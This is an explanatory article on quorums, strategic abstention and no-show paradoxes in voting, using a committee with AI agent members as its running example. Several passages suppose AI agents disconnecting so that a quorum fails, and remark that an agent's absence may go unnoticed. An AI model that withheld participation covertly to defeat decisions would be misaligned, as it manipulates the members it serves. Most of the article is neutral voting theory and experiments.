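# Strategic abstention and quorum manipulation by AI agents voting in committees

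## What are a quorum, an abstention and an absence?

A quorum is the minimum participation a body needs for its decision to be valid. Most parliaments, councils and boards have one, and it can give opponents of a proposal a way to defeat it without voting against it. For example, a committee has six human members, three AI agents and a quorum of five. An AI agent here is a system built on an AI model that casts or withholds votes without a person making each choice. The committee is considering a motion to move the organisation's data to a new hosting company. Two members are away. Of the seven present, four support the motion, while one person and two agents oppose it. If all seven vote, the motion passes by four to three. But if the person leaves the room and the two agents disconnect before the vote, only four members remain, one short of the quorum, and the motion cannot pass.

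This manoeuvre is called quorum-breaking. Members stay away on purpose so that too few are present for a valid decision. It works only when the supporters cannot fill the quorum alone, and it helps the absentees only when they like the default outcome, which is whatever happens if the body makes no valid decision. The default is usually that nothing changes, so here the old hosting company keeps the work. If the old contract had been about to run out, the default would have been no hosting at all, and the three members might have stayed and argued.

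A motion that fails for lack of a quorum has not lost a vote, and Flater (2024), in *Measuring social consensus*, distinguishes the two cases. Flater, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats voting as a way to measure agreement. A valid count that falls short is evidence about what the members want, whereas a missed quorum is a "null result", an absence of evidence. The economists Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, model only acceptance and rejection, and they count a missed quorum as rejection. That is a fair simplification for a motion that gets one chance. Flater's distinction is more useful for a motion that can be voted on again the next week with more members present, because the walkout may only have delayed the decision.

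According to Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a digest of the best-known American manual of meeting procedure, a quorum can lapse when members leave, but it is presumed to continue until the chair or another member points out that it has gone. In the meantime, members may continue debating but may not conduct substantive business. If the chair overlooks the departures and the remaining four vote anyway, their decision normally stands unless there is clear and convincing proof that no quorum was present. An agent dropping off a video call may be easier to overlook than a person leaving the room.

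### Staying in the room

A member who abstains takes part in the vote without choosing yes or no. An absent member does not take part at all, and so may not count toward the quorum. If the three opponents had stayed and abstained, seven members would have been present, which is enough for a quorum. The motion would then have passed by four votes to none, even though the opponents withheld the same votes as they did by being absent.

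Most bodies count a quorum by how many members are present, however few of them vote. *Quorum Calculations* (Allen, 2014) describes this practice in North Carolina local government and quotes three parliamentary manuals to the same effect. In Allen's example, a town committee wants to ban dancing in the street. It has five members after a resignation, and three attend. One of them asks to sit the item out because her ice cream stand profits from the dancers. She still counts toward the quorum, so the committee may go ahead.

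Flater also describes a quorum that requires a minimum number of members not to abstain. The US Congress used a rule of this kind until 1890, counting only yes and no votes toward the quorum. Under such a rule, the three opponents can break the quorum without leaving the room, because if they abstain, the clerk counts only four votes. Laruelle and Valenciano exclude this type of quorum from their analysis because it has a perverse effect. A member who switches from a no vote to an abstention can defeat a motion that would otherwise have passed.

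The usual rule, under which everyone who takes part helps to meet the quorum whichever way they vote, is a participation quorum. An approval quorum is a requirement that yes votes alone reach a set number or a set share of all members. Write Y for the yes votes, N for the no votes, A for the abstentions and n for the whole membership, and let k be the fraction that the rules fix. A participation quorum then requires

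Y + A + N > kn

and an approval quorum requires

Y > kn.

On the committee of nine, k = 1/2 gives the participation quorum of five. An approval quorum with k = 1/4, which Laruelle and Valenciano report for referendums in Germany and Hungary, requires more than 2.25 yes votes, so at least three. The four supporters meet that quorum on their own, so the opponents gain nothing by leaving.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls a participation quorum a "turn-out quorum" in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022). It gives the example of an electorate in which 48% favour a proposal, 5% oppose it and 47% intend to stay at home. If turnout must reach half the electorate, the 5% can defeat the proposal by staying at home too, which lowers turnout from 53% to 48%.

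The value of n depends on whether vacant seats count. Allen gives the example of a seven-seat board with three vacancies and a majority quorum. All four remaining members must attend if vacant seats count, but only three if they don't. North Carolina law excludes vacant seats for city councils but counts them for county boards. A committee that permanently lost one of its agents would also have to decide whether to count the empty seat.

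### A majority of what?

The quorum determines whether a vote is valid. A separate rule determines whether the motion passes, and "a majority" is an incomplete statement of that rule. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2005) asks, "a majority (or supermajority) of what?" The table shows the effect of a missing vote under the three usual answers, for a body whose quorum counts everyone present. The examples come from Laruelle and Valenciano.

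| Base of the majority | An abstention counts as | An absence counts as | Does an abstention help meet the quorum? | Does an absence help meet the quorum? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Nothing | Nothing | Yes | No | Swedish parliament |
| Members present | A no | Nothing | Yes | No | Finnish parliament |
| All members | A no | A no | Yes | No | Hungarian parliament, electing a prime minister |

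Eight of the committee's nine members attend its next meeting, and one person is away. Four members vote yes, three vote no, and one of the agents abstains. The motion passes under the top row because four is a majority of the seven votes cast. It fails under the middle row because four is exactly half of the eight members present, and under the bottom row because four is less than half of all nine members.

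If the abstaining agent disconnects instead, seven members are present and the motion also passes under the rule in the middle row. A member with no preference who doesn't want to affect the result must therefore be absent if the rule requires a majority of members present, but can either abstain or be absent if it requires a majority of votes cast. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the member has no neutral option.

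In larger bodies, the base (votes cast or all members) can matter more than the fraction required. Vermeule gives the case of a chamber of 100 in which 40 members vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. At least 60 members participate, so the quorum of 51 is met. The measure passes if the rules require a majority, or even two thirds, of votes cast. It fails if they require a majority of all members, because it is 11 votes short of 51.

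Drafters do not always make clear which base they mean. The Alabama constitution requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill, and a judge whom Vermeule quotes found three possible readings of those words. In the 105-member lower house, a bill might need 53 votes, or 27 (a majority of a bare quorum), or just a majority of the votes cast, in which case it could pass by ten to five if most of those present did not vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, a majority of the members "present and voting" can overrule the president on a point of order. Without the words "and voting", every abstention would help the president.

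The effect of an abstention can also vary within a single institution. In the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states vote, an abstention counts as a vote against when a decision needs a qualified majority, which requires 55% of the states with 65% of the population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). When a decision needs unanimity, an abstention does not prevent it (Council of the EU, *Voting system*).

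If a motion needs yes votes from a majority of all members, a quorum of half has no further effect, because the yes votes alone must exceed half. The New York State Senate's *Quorum and majority* gives the statute that applies both rules to public boards: a majority of the whole number of members is a quorum, and no fewer than that may act. On a board of nine, five members must agree, even if others leave.

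### Why bodies have quorums

If a committee has no quorum and decides by a majority of votes cast, a single yes can carry a motion when everyone else abstains or is absent. On 10 August 1787, delegates to the convention that wrote the US Constitution debated how strongly to guard against this, as recorded in James Madison's notes, reproduced in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 5, Clauses 1–4*. George Mason wanted a majority quorum because the country was large and its interests diverse. He said members from the central states could always be on the spot, and could pass what they pleased by arriving early or staying after the others left. He worried that distant regions would have no voice in a thin house, and that a low quorum might leave the country under a "Juncto", a small clique. Oliver Ellsworth added that it would be "a pleasing ground of confidence to the people"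 that a few men could not impose laws or burdens on them.

Vermeule makes Mason's fear more precise by defining an outcome error as any difference between what a body decides and what it would have decided with every member present. Absences don't cause an error if both sides are missing members in proportion, but they can if the majority is missing a larger share of its members than the minority. A quorum reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a chamber of 100 with 51 present, a measure can pass by 26 to 25 that the full chamber would have rejected by 74 to 26.

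Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 saw a danger in setting the quorum too high. John Mercer warned that it would let a few members throw the government into convulsions "by seceding at a critical moment", and said this had already happened in some states. Gouverneur Morris feared that a small group would practice extortion by threatening to leave when part of the country urgently needed help. Mason acknowledged the inconvenience but said that fear of a walkout had once done good by stopping an issue of paper money in Virginia. The convention rejected a proposal for lower quorums by nine states to two, then gave each house the power to compel absent members to attend.

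Morris also argued that a low quorum would encourage members to attend, because they would know that others could take advantage of their absence. This is in tension with a later argument by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Vermeule quotes. Bentham thought the chief use of a quorum was to bring members in, because when too few attend, business stalls, and the leaders fear an uproar and fetch the absent members. Both may well be right about members who are merely idle. But only Morris's incentive works on a member who wants the business to fail, because that member wants the stall that Bentham relied on to improve attendance.

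### Why a vote goes missing

Suppose the committee's minutes show only that one of the agents cast no vote. The agent, or whoever instructed it, may have wanted the motion to fail and expected a missing vote to do more damage than a no. Or the agent may have been unable to tell which hosting company was better and left the choice to members who could, which is sometimes best for the committee. There may also have been a technical failure, such as a request that timed out, an expired credential, or a reply in a format the voting software could not read. The count is the same in each case, but the committee should respond differently. A penalty large enough to deter agents from withholding votes strategically would be unfair to an agent that was honestly unsure, and it would not prevent technical failures.

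Human committees and legislatures have long faced this uncertainty. Vermeule writes of the "strategic ambiguity" of nonparticipation. A legislator who stays away can cite other business or a wish to suspend judgment, and colleagues often cannot tell whether that is true, though it often probably is. Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders, whose studies Vermeule cites, found that the best predictor of who missed votes in the US Congress of 1995–96 was the vote's timing within the week and the session. The chance of casting the deciding vote mattered less. AI agents cannot explain an absence by travel, but a server outage would be an equally innocent explanation. There is no such uncertainty about the ice cream seller in Allen's example, because she gave her reason before the vote.

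In AI research, "abstention" usually means that a model declines to answer a question because it is unsure. A committee member can abstain for other reasons too, for example because an abstention has the same effect as a no vote when a motion needs a majority of the members present. If a model abstains in the research sense, by returning no answer when the committee asks for its vote, the committee may count it as absent.

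## When does staying away change the result?

The walkout over the hosting contract worked because only four supporters were in the room. A fifth would have completed the quorum.

In general, suppose a body has n members, of whom S support a motion and the other n − S oppose it. The motion passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes and at least q members take part, where q is the participation quorum expressed as a number of members. Assume for now that every member can attend. If they all vote, the motion passes when S > n − S, which is the same as S > n/2. If all the opponents stay away, only S members take part, so the motion fails when S < q. A full boycott therefore changes the result exactly when

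n/2 < S < q.

If S is n/2 or less, the opponents win by voting. If S is q or more, the supporters are a quorum on their own.

In a chamber of 150 seats with a quorum of 100, opponents can block a majority of 76 to 99 by staying away, because 51 absences bring attendance below 100. A majority of 76 leaves 74 opponents, so the boycott works even if 23 of them attend. With a majority of 99, all 51 opponents must stay away, and the motion passes if any one of them attends.

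If the quorum is a simple majority, 76 members in this chamber, there is no exposed range. A motion needs at least 76 supporters to win when everyone votes, and those 76 are enough for a quorum. The exposed range exists only when the quorum is larger than the majority needed to win when everyone votes. Two of the parliamentary rules that Laruelle and Valenciano collected have no exposed range. The British House of Commons has a quorum of 40 out of 650. Latvia's parliament needs two thirds of its members present to amend the constitution, but two thirds of those present must also vote yes.

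### When supporters may be missing

A simple-majority quorum protects a majority only if enough of its members attend. Suppose that in the earlier committee of nine, with its quorum of five, six members support a motion and three oppose it. If all six supporters attend, they meet the quorum without the opponents and the motion passes. But suppose each supporter has an independent 0.1 probability of being absent, the opponents can always choose whether to attend, and a tied vote fails.

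Let X be the number of supporters who attend. It follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = 6) = 0.9⁶ = 0.5314

P(X = 5) = 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 = 0.3543

P(X = 4) = 15 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1² = 0.0984

If the three opponents boycott the meeting, the motion fails when four or fewer supporters attend. The probability of this is 1 − 0.5314 − 0.3543 = 0.1143, or 11.4%. If the opponents attend and vote no, the motion fails when three or fewer supporters attend, because three against three is a tie. The probability of this is 0.1143 − 0.0984 = 0.0159, or 1.6%. The whole difference comes from meetings with exactly four supporters, where the motion passes four to three if the opponents vote and lacks a quorum if they stay away.

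The boycott is still unlikely to succeed, but it is about seven times as likely to as voting no. It also needs all three opponents to take part. The next table gives the chance that the motion fails when some of them stay away and the rest vote no.

| Opponents who stay away | The motion fails if this many supporters attend | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or fewer | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 or fewer | 0.1% |
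| 2 | 3 or fewer | 1.6% |
| 3 | 4 or fewer | 11.4% |

An opponent who stays away alone hurts their own side, because the other two still help to fill the quorum and the motion has one fewer vote against it. If two stay away, their side does only as well as if all three had voted. An opponent who expects the other two to vote should vote too, and one who expects them to stay away should also stay away. Both patterns, all three voting and all three staying away, are stable. Moving from one to the other takes coordinated non-participation, meaning that several voters stay away together, by agreement or because they reason alike.

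The advantage of a boycott also depends on the size of the opposition. With five supporters and four opponents, a boycott and a united no vote are equally effective because each defeats the motion if even one supporter is missing, which happens 41% of the time.

It is reasonable to assume that people with separate diaries are absent independently, but less so for AI agents. Suppose three of the six supporters are agents on one server, which is down 10% of the time, while the three human supporters are each absent with probability 0.1 as before. A boycott now defeats the motion 12.5% of the time, and voting no defeats it 10.1% of the time, because at most three supporters remain when the server is down and the opponents can then defeat the motion by voting. Shared failures generally make the motion more likely to fail, but in this case they remove most of the advantage of a boycott over voting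 no.

### The participation criterion

For a single opponent, the choice depends on what everyone else does. Leave that opponent out of the count and let Y be the other members' yes votes, N their no votes and A their abstentions. The opponent is pivotal, meaning that their choice changes the result, in two situations:

- Y = N + 1, and the others already make a quorum. A no vote turns a narrow win for the motion into a tie, so the opponent should vote.
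- Y + A + N = q − 1, and Y is at least N + 2. The opponent's arrival completes the quorum, and the motion passes in spite of the extra no. The opponent should stay away.

Neither choice is best for an opponent in every case, so an opponent has to predict attendance. A supporter doesn't need to, since Laruelle and Valenciano prove that voting yes is never worse than abstaining, voting no or staying at home. A yes vote adds to both the majority and the quorum.

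*Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness* (Pauly, 2013) gives an example with five voters and a quorum of three. Two vote yes, one votes no and two do not vote. The motion passes by two to one, but only because the opponent's sincere no vote brings turnout up to the quorum. If the opponent had not voted either, there would have been only two votes and the status quo would have survived.

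A voting rule meets the participation criterion if no voter ever gets a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying away. A failure of the criterion is called a no-show paradox, a name Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams introduced in 1983 in their work on elections with ranked ballots. In *The voter who wasn't there* (2002), Côrte-Real and Pereira found the paradox in yes-or-no votes too, and traced it to the turnout and quorum conditions in real voting rules.

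Côrte-Real and Pereira also prove that when people are free to abstain, no rule can ensure a representative result without restrictive assumptions about what the non-voters want. They recommend that whoever writes the rule first decide what an abstention means and then derive the rule from that. A committee that treats absence as indifference has little use for a quorum, while one that treats it as contentment with the status quo might count every absence as a no vote.

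Pauly objects that strategic absence forces voters to guess the turnout, and that they may guess wrong. If an opponent stays away and the vote reaches its quorum anyway, the proposal faces one fewer no vote.

### Why an approval quorum is different

Let a be the number of yes votes an approval quorum requires. Consider one opponent again, and suppose the other members cast Y yes votes and N no votes.

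If the opponent stays away, the motion passes when Y > N and Y ≥ a.

If the opponent votes no, it passes when Y > N + 1 and Y ≥ a.

If the second pair of conditions holds, so does the first, so a motion that passes despite the opponent's no vote would also have passed if they had stayed away. Voting no is therefore never worse than staying away, and it is better when Y = N + 1 and Y ≥ a, because it creates a tie. This is true whatever the others do, so the opponent doesn't need to predict their behavior.

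The proof assumes that voting takes no effort. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, a coin flip settles ties and each voter values a win at 1, so a vote that makes or breaks a tie is worth one half. Under an approval quorum, a supporter of the status quo votes only if half the chance of making or breaking a tie is at least as large as the effort of voting, measured on the same scale. If the chance is too small, they stay at home to save the effort, and the model has outcomes in which every opponent of change does so under either type of quorum. An AI agent that is already connected to the meeting is probably closer to the case where voting takes no effort.

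Opponents can still defeat a motion by staying away when an approval quorum is added to a participation quorum. Laruelle and Valenciano report that Turkey's parliament required more than a third of all members to be present for ordinary motions, with yes votes from a majority of those present and from more than a quarter of all members. If supporters in the chamber are 30% of the membership and opponents are 10%, the motion passes if the opponents stay but fails if they leave, because attendance then falls below a third.

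Pauly asked whether any other rule would make sincere voting safe. He considered rules that treat all voters alike, always either adopt or reject the proposal, adopt it if everyone votes yes, and never adopt it without more yes votes than no votes. He also required that if a proposal with majority support fails for lack of votes, it must still fail when fewer people vote. Among such rules, only those with an approval quorum make a sincere vote the best choice for supporters and opponents alike, whatever the others do. (A rule with no quorum at all counts as an approval quorum of one.)

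The proof covers voters who want the change and voters who want the status quo. Pauly notes that some people care more about getting a valid decision than about which side wins. If a missed quorum has a consequence of its own, such as sending the question back to a city council, even a symmetric version of the approval quorum can give these voters a reason to vote insincerely.

In one of Pauly's counterexamples, a motion needs yes votes from more than half of all members, and there is also a participation quorum larger than that. An absence then counts against the motion just as a no vote does, and it may also break the quorum, so staying away is never worse for an opponent than voting no. The 150-seat chamber would work like this if its motions needed 76 yes votes as well as 100 members present. An opponent who left alone would take no risk, unlike the lone absentee on the committee of nine.

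### Ranked ballots

If a committee has more than two options, a voter can benefit from staying away even without a quorum rule. This can happen under instant runoff, also called ranked-choice voting or, when it fills a single place, the single transferable vote. Each voter ranks the options. If no option has a majority of first places, the option with the fewest is eliminated and its ballots go to the next choice marked on each. This repeats until one option has a majority.

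Suppose 15 voters are choosing between hosting companies A, B and C:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A > B > C |
| 4 | B > C > A |
| 6 | C > B > A |

B has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Its four ballots move to C, which beats A by ten to five. If two of the five voters in the top row stay away, A has only three first places and is eliminated instead. The three remaining ballots from the top row move to B, which beats C by seven to six. The two absentees get their second choice instead of their last.

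Staying away is certain to change the result only if exactly two voters do it. If one voter stays home, A and B tie for last place with four votes each. If three do, B and C tie in the final round with six votes each. In both cases the result depends on the tie-break.

*The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (McCune and Wilson, 2024) illustrates a related effect with the ballots from a 2023 city council election in Minneapolis. After the weakest candidate was eliminated, Soren Stevenson had 3,640 first-place votes, Andrea Jenkins 3,591 and Terry White 668. White was eliminated next, and Jenkins won by 3,894 votes to 3,856. The paper then adds 3,000 hypothetical voters who rank White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last. White would then have 3,668 first-place votes, so Jenkins would be eliminated and Stevenson would beat White by 5,070 to 4,680.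 By voting, the 3,000 would have elected their last choice instead of their second.

By McCune and Wilson's formula, adding anywhere from 2,924 to 3,389 voters would have had this effect. These numbers are large compared with the 7,899 ballots in the three-way count, so the real election was not close to the paradox. In a standard model where every split of the electorate among the six possible rankings is equally likely, 7.29% of three-candidate elections are susceptible to the paradox. McCune and Wilson regard results from such models as upper bounds on how often it happens in practice.

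The risk is higher when opinions lie along a single line, such as from cheap to secure. In the 15-voter example the order is A, B, C, and no one ranks the middle option last. In *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, Mohsin (2026) simulated 100,000 elections, each with five options placed at random on a line and voters spread evenly along it. The middle option won a final round against its right-hand neighbour in about 5.2% of them. In about 19% of those cases, a group of voters at the far left could have elected an option they preferred by abstaining. This is only one of several routes to the paradox, and Mohsin found that it became much more frequent as the number of options grew. The paradox can also occur in a small electorate, as in Mohsin's seven-voter example, which relies on a tie-break.

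Finding an opportunity to change the result by staying away can be hard. For many voting rules the search is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. However, Mohsin and colleagues reported that standard optimisation software handled up to 100 voters and ten options reasonably well. A committee is much smaller, so the harder part is knowing how the other members will vote.

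### Condorcet rules

Company B arguably should have won the original 15-voter election, since ten voters prefer it to A and nine prefer it to C. An option that beats every other option head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should be elected whenever it exists. A voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is a Condorcet rule. Under such a rule, B would have won if the two voters who stayed at home had voted.

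When opinions lie along a line, Condorcet rules are immune to the paradox. Suppose A wins, and some voters who prefer B to A consider staying away. At least as many voters prefer A to B as prefer B to A, and the absences only remove votes for B over A, so B cannot become the Condorcet winner. On a line there is always an option that no other beats, so a Condorcet rule never needs another way of choosing. Mohsin proves that the immunity holds for groups of absentees as well as for individuals.

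When opinions don't fit on a line, there may be no Condorcet winner. A majority can prefer A to B, another B to D, another D to C and another C to A. Condorcet rules differ in how they choose from such a cycle. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that every Condorcet rule violates the participation criterion for some set of ballots when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters. With three options or fewer, some Condorcet rules satisfy it.

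For committees, it matters whether 25 is the smallest number of voters at which the two requirements conflict. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, settled this by translating the requirements into a logical formula and having a computer search for a rule that met both. With four or more options, no such rule exists for 12 or more voters. Their proof starts from a set of ballots with a symmetry between the options, so it only has to consider half of the possible winners. It then adds and removes voters in small groups, and the participation criterion limits how the winner can change at each step. Eventually the ballots have a Condorcet winner that those limits rule out.

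With four options and up to 11 voters, the search found a rule under which no voter gains by abstaining. The rule is a look-up table with 1,204,215 entries, one for each possible pattern of head-to-head margins. Brandt and colleagues conclude that strategic abstention "need not be a concern" for committees of that size. That is true only if the committee uses their table or another rule with the same property, because well-known Condorcet rules fail with fewer voters. Kemeny's rule, which finds the ranking that agrees best with the voters' head-to-head preferences and elects the option at the top, can fail with four voters. Maximin, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, can fail with seven.

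The failure of maximin is short enough to show in full. Six members rank four hosting companies:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | C > A > B > D |
| 2 | B > D > C > A |
| 1 | A > B > D > C |
| 1 | D > C > A > B |

A beats B by four to two, D beats C by four to two, C beats A by five to one and B beats D by five to one. The other two comparisons are ties. B and C have the smallest worst defeats, so one of them wins on a tie-break. Suppose it is B. If a seventh member, an AI agent, connects and votes A > B > C > D, B's defeat by A grows to five to two while C's worst defeat shrinks to four to three, so C wins. The agent prefers B to C and would have got B by staying offline. If the tie-break favours C instead, a seventh member who votes D > C > B > A gets B but would have got C by staying offline, so the problem arises however the tie is broken.

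Scoring rules for ranked ballots avoid this flaw. They give each option points for its place on each ballot, and the option with the most points wins. Moulin notes that these rules satisfy the participation criterion. A sincere ballot never gives more points to an option the voter likes less, so it cannot lift that option past one the voter prefers. But adding a participation quorum brings the paradox back, since a ballot for a losing option can be the one that meets the quorum.

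## When is abstaining good for the committee?

The members discussed so far withhold votes to get their own way. But committee members often want the same thing, such as the hosting company least likely to lose data, and differ only in how much they know. A member who knows little can then help the others by abstaining, even if voting takes no effort.

The usual starting point is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, which assumes that nobody abstains and that members choose between two options, one of which is right. It states that if members judge independently, are equally reliable and are more often right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. Suppose each member is right with probability 0.6. A majority of three is right if all three members are (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432),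 for a total of 64.8%. With nine members the majority is right 73% of the time, and with 101 members about 98%. If members are more often wrong than right, larger groups are less reliable. With a probability of 0.4 each, three members reach the right answer 35% of the time and nine members 27%.

When some members know more than others, extra votes can make the group less accurate, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, consider a group of three in which one member is right 90% of the time and the other two 65%. If all three vote, the majority is right 83% of the time, compared with 90% if only the expert votes.

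The two less informed members can outvote the expert only when they agree with each other. Let p be the expert's chance of being right and q the chance for each of the others. It is better for all three to vote when

(q / (1 − q))² > p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so q must be above 0.75. But if only one of the two abstains, the expert and the remaining member sometimes disagree, and a coin toss settles the tie. The group is right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than if all three had voted. As with the boycott on the committee of nine, abstaining helps only if the others do the same.

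### The swing voter's curse

In that example, everyone knows who the expert is. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, showed that an uninformed voter may do better to abstain even without knowing which voters are informed or how many there are.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative, which is better only if it turns out to be cheap. At least one voter knows the cost. The uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is high, so any of them deciding alone would keep the status quo. Their reasoning in a group goes as follows:

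1. Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo. One of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only when the cost is low. An uninformed vote for the status quo therefore matters only when it is a mistake.
2. Suppose they all choose the alternative instead. Now the only votes for the status quo come from informed voters who know that the cost is high, so an uninformed vote for the alternative is a mistake whenever it matters.
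3. Suppose all the other uninformed voters abstain. The informed voters all vote the same way, so one more vote changes the result only if there is exactly one informed voter and the new vote goes against that person, forcing a tie. The remaining uninformed voter does better to abstain too.

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. The company that wins an oil lease has often paid too much, because it won only by valuing the lease more highly than every other bidder did. Bidders and voters should both ask what must be true if their bid or vote decides the outcome.

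The general model includes partisans, who prefer one option whatever the facts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that an uninformed, non-partisan voter who would be equally happy voting for either option is always better off abstaining. Fey and Kim (2000) corrected an error in the proof, which they credit Bahar Leventoglu with finding, and the conclusion still holds. *Aggregating Information by Voting* extends the argument to voters whose knowledge differs by degree. Every voter in that model leans toward one option, but many still abstain.

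Feddersen and Pesendorfer wanted to explain why people who have already gone to the polls skip some questions on the ballot. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The effort of getting to the polls can't explain that gap.

### Do people abstain when they should?

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested the theory on 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. For each group, a monitor rolled a die to choose one of two jars. Jar 1 held six white balls and two red ones, and jar 2 held six white and two yellow. Each student drew one ball in private. A red or yellow ball revealed the jar, but three times in four the student drew a white ball, which gave no information about it. The students then voted for a jar or abstained,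 and each earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer acting as a partisan cast two or four votes for jar 1.

Students who saw a coloured ball voted for the right jar every time. The table shows what the others did.

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer's votes for jar 1 | Uninformed students who abstained | Who voted for jar 2 | Predicted share voting for jar 2 |
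|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 19% | 77% | 76% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 73% | 7% | 0% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 63% | 30% | 33% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 38% | 58% | 73% |

Without partisans, most uninformed students abstained, as the theory predicts. With partisans, many voted for jar 2, even when they knew that jar 1 was more likely. This made sense because their votes cancelled some of the computer's and left the decision to the students who had seen a coloured ball. An uninformed member can therefore sometimes help more by voting than by abstaining. For example, if one agent always backs the same hosting company, a colleague who knows nothing about hosting may help by voting against it. A follow-up experiment, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), found very similar behaviour in groups three times as large, with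 slightly more votes that the theory could not explain.

Morton and Tyran studied people who know exactly how good everyone's information is, as members of a standing committee often do. They put 141 participants in Copenhagen into fixed groups of three and gave each member a private hint about which of two boxes held a prize. Every member gained 30 points if the majority chose the right box and lost 70 if it chose the wrong one.

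| Reliability of the three members | Group is right if all vote | Group is right if the less informed abstain | How often the less informed abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| 83%, 83%, 79% | 91% | 83% | 32% |

The less informed members were right to abstain in the first kind of group, and nearly always did. In the other two kinds they should have voted, but they often deferred to people who were only four percentage points more reliable. The groups in the middle row had two less informed members, so an abstention rate of 42% means that both left the decision to the supposed expert in at most 42% of rounds. 72 participants played under both the first and second conditions. When they were less informed, half of them usually abstained in the first and voted in the second, and another 47% usually abstained in both.

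Poor information alone doesn't explain this. Members who were 65% reliable abstained 92% of the time when their group included an expert, but only 7% of the time when all three members were 65% reliable. Morton and Tyran suggest that people follow a norm of letting experts decide, even when this makes the group less accurate.

### Agents that learn when to vote

To defer sensibly, members need to know how reliable they are. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models agents that learn this from practice. Each agent has a fixed probability p of answering a question correctly, but doesn't know p. It answers practice questions in private and finds out after each one whether it was right. It then decides whether to vote on a final question.

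The agent's belief about p is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With α = β = 1, every value of p is equally likely. Each correct answer adds 1 to α and each wrong answer adds 1 to β. The agent's confidence is the probability, according to this curve, that p is above a critical value, which Karge sets to 0.5. The agent votes only if its confidence is above a set threshold. For example, an agent that starts with α = β = 1 and gets three questions right and two wrong has α = 4 and β = 3. Its confidence is about 0.66, so it votes if the threshold is 0.5 and abstains if the threshold is 0.75.

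Karge simulated groups in which half the agents were strong, answering correctly 75% of the time, and half were weak, answering correctly 35% of the time. Each agent answered 19 practice questions and, at a threshold of 0.5, voted only if it got at least ten right. A strong agent passes this test 99% of the time and a weak one 9%, so the average reliability of those who vote is about 72%, compared with 55% for the whole group. In a group of 50, these abstentions raise the chance of a correct majority from about 73% to about 99%.

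In the simulations, groups that could abstain did better than the same groups without abstention, and better than groups whose members were all 55% reliable. They kept this advantage even when strong agents initially underestimated their own reliability and weak agents overestimated theirs, because practice corrected most of the error. But very high thresholds were harmful. At a threshold of 0.99, an agent needs 15 correct answers out of 19 to vote, and more than half of the strong agents abstain.

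Karge also proves a minimum for the probability that the majority is right. Let qᵢ be the chance that agent i votes and T the number of rounds, including the final one. Then

P(majority is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−M² / 2V), where

M = Σ (2pᵢ − 1)qᵢ and V = Σ [(T − 1)(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4].

M is the right option's expected lead, and the guarantee is informative only if M is positive. V limits how much chance in the practice results and final answers can change that lead. As the group grows, the guaranteed probability approaches 1 if the agents' average reliability stays above 0.5 by a fixed margin and every agent with p of at least 0.5 keeps some minimum chance of voting.

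The guarantee is weak for groups the size of a committee. For the 50 agents above, it is only that the majority will be right at least 17% of the time. Raising it to 95% would take nearly 800 such agents. More practice can weaken the guarantee, because each round adds to V. With 99 practice questions it drops to about 7%, although the agents judge themselves more accurately. Karge describes the formula as a worst-case bound, and the simulated groups did far better than that bound.

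A more practical problem is that the test compares an agent with a coin toss rather than with its colleagues. Morton and Tyran's members who are right 65% of the time would usually pass it and vote, and the group would lose the benefit of its expert. A critical value of 0.75 would suit that group, but choosing it would require knowing how good the expert was.

The model also assumes that p is the same for every question and that agents always find out whether they were right. An agent with a good record on software purchases might be far less reliable on an employment dispute, but its confidence would not change. A committee that picks one hosting company may never learn how the other would have performed.

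### Abstaining to save effort

Abstention does not improve a decision if the people who abstain are as well informed as those who vote. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) uses a model in which the better option is the one most people prefer and voting has a cost. People vote only if that cost is no higher than their own estimate of the chance that their vote will decide the outcome.

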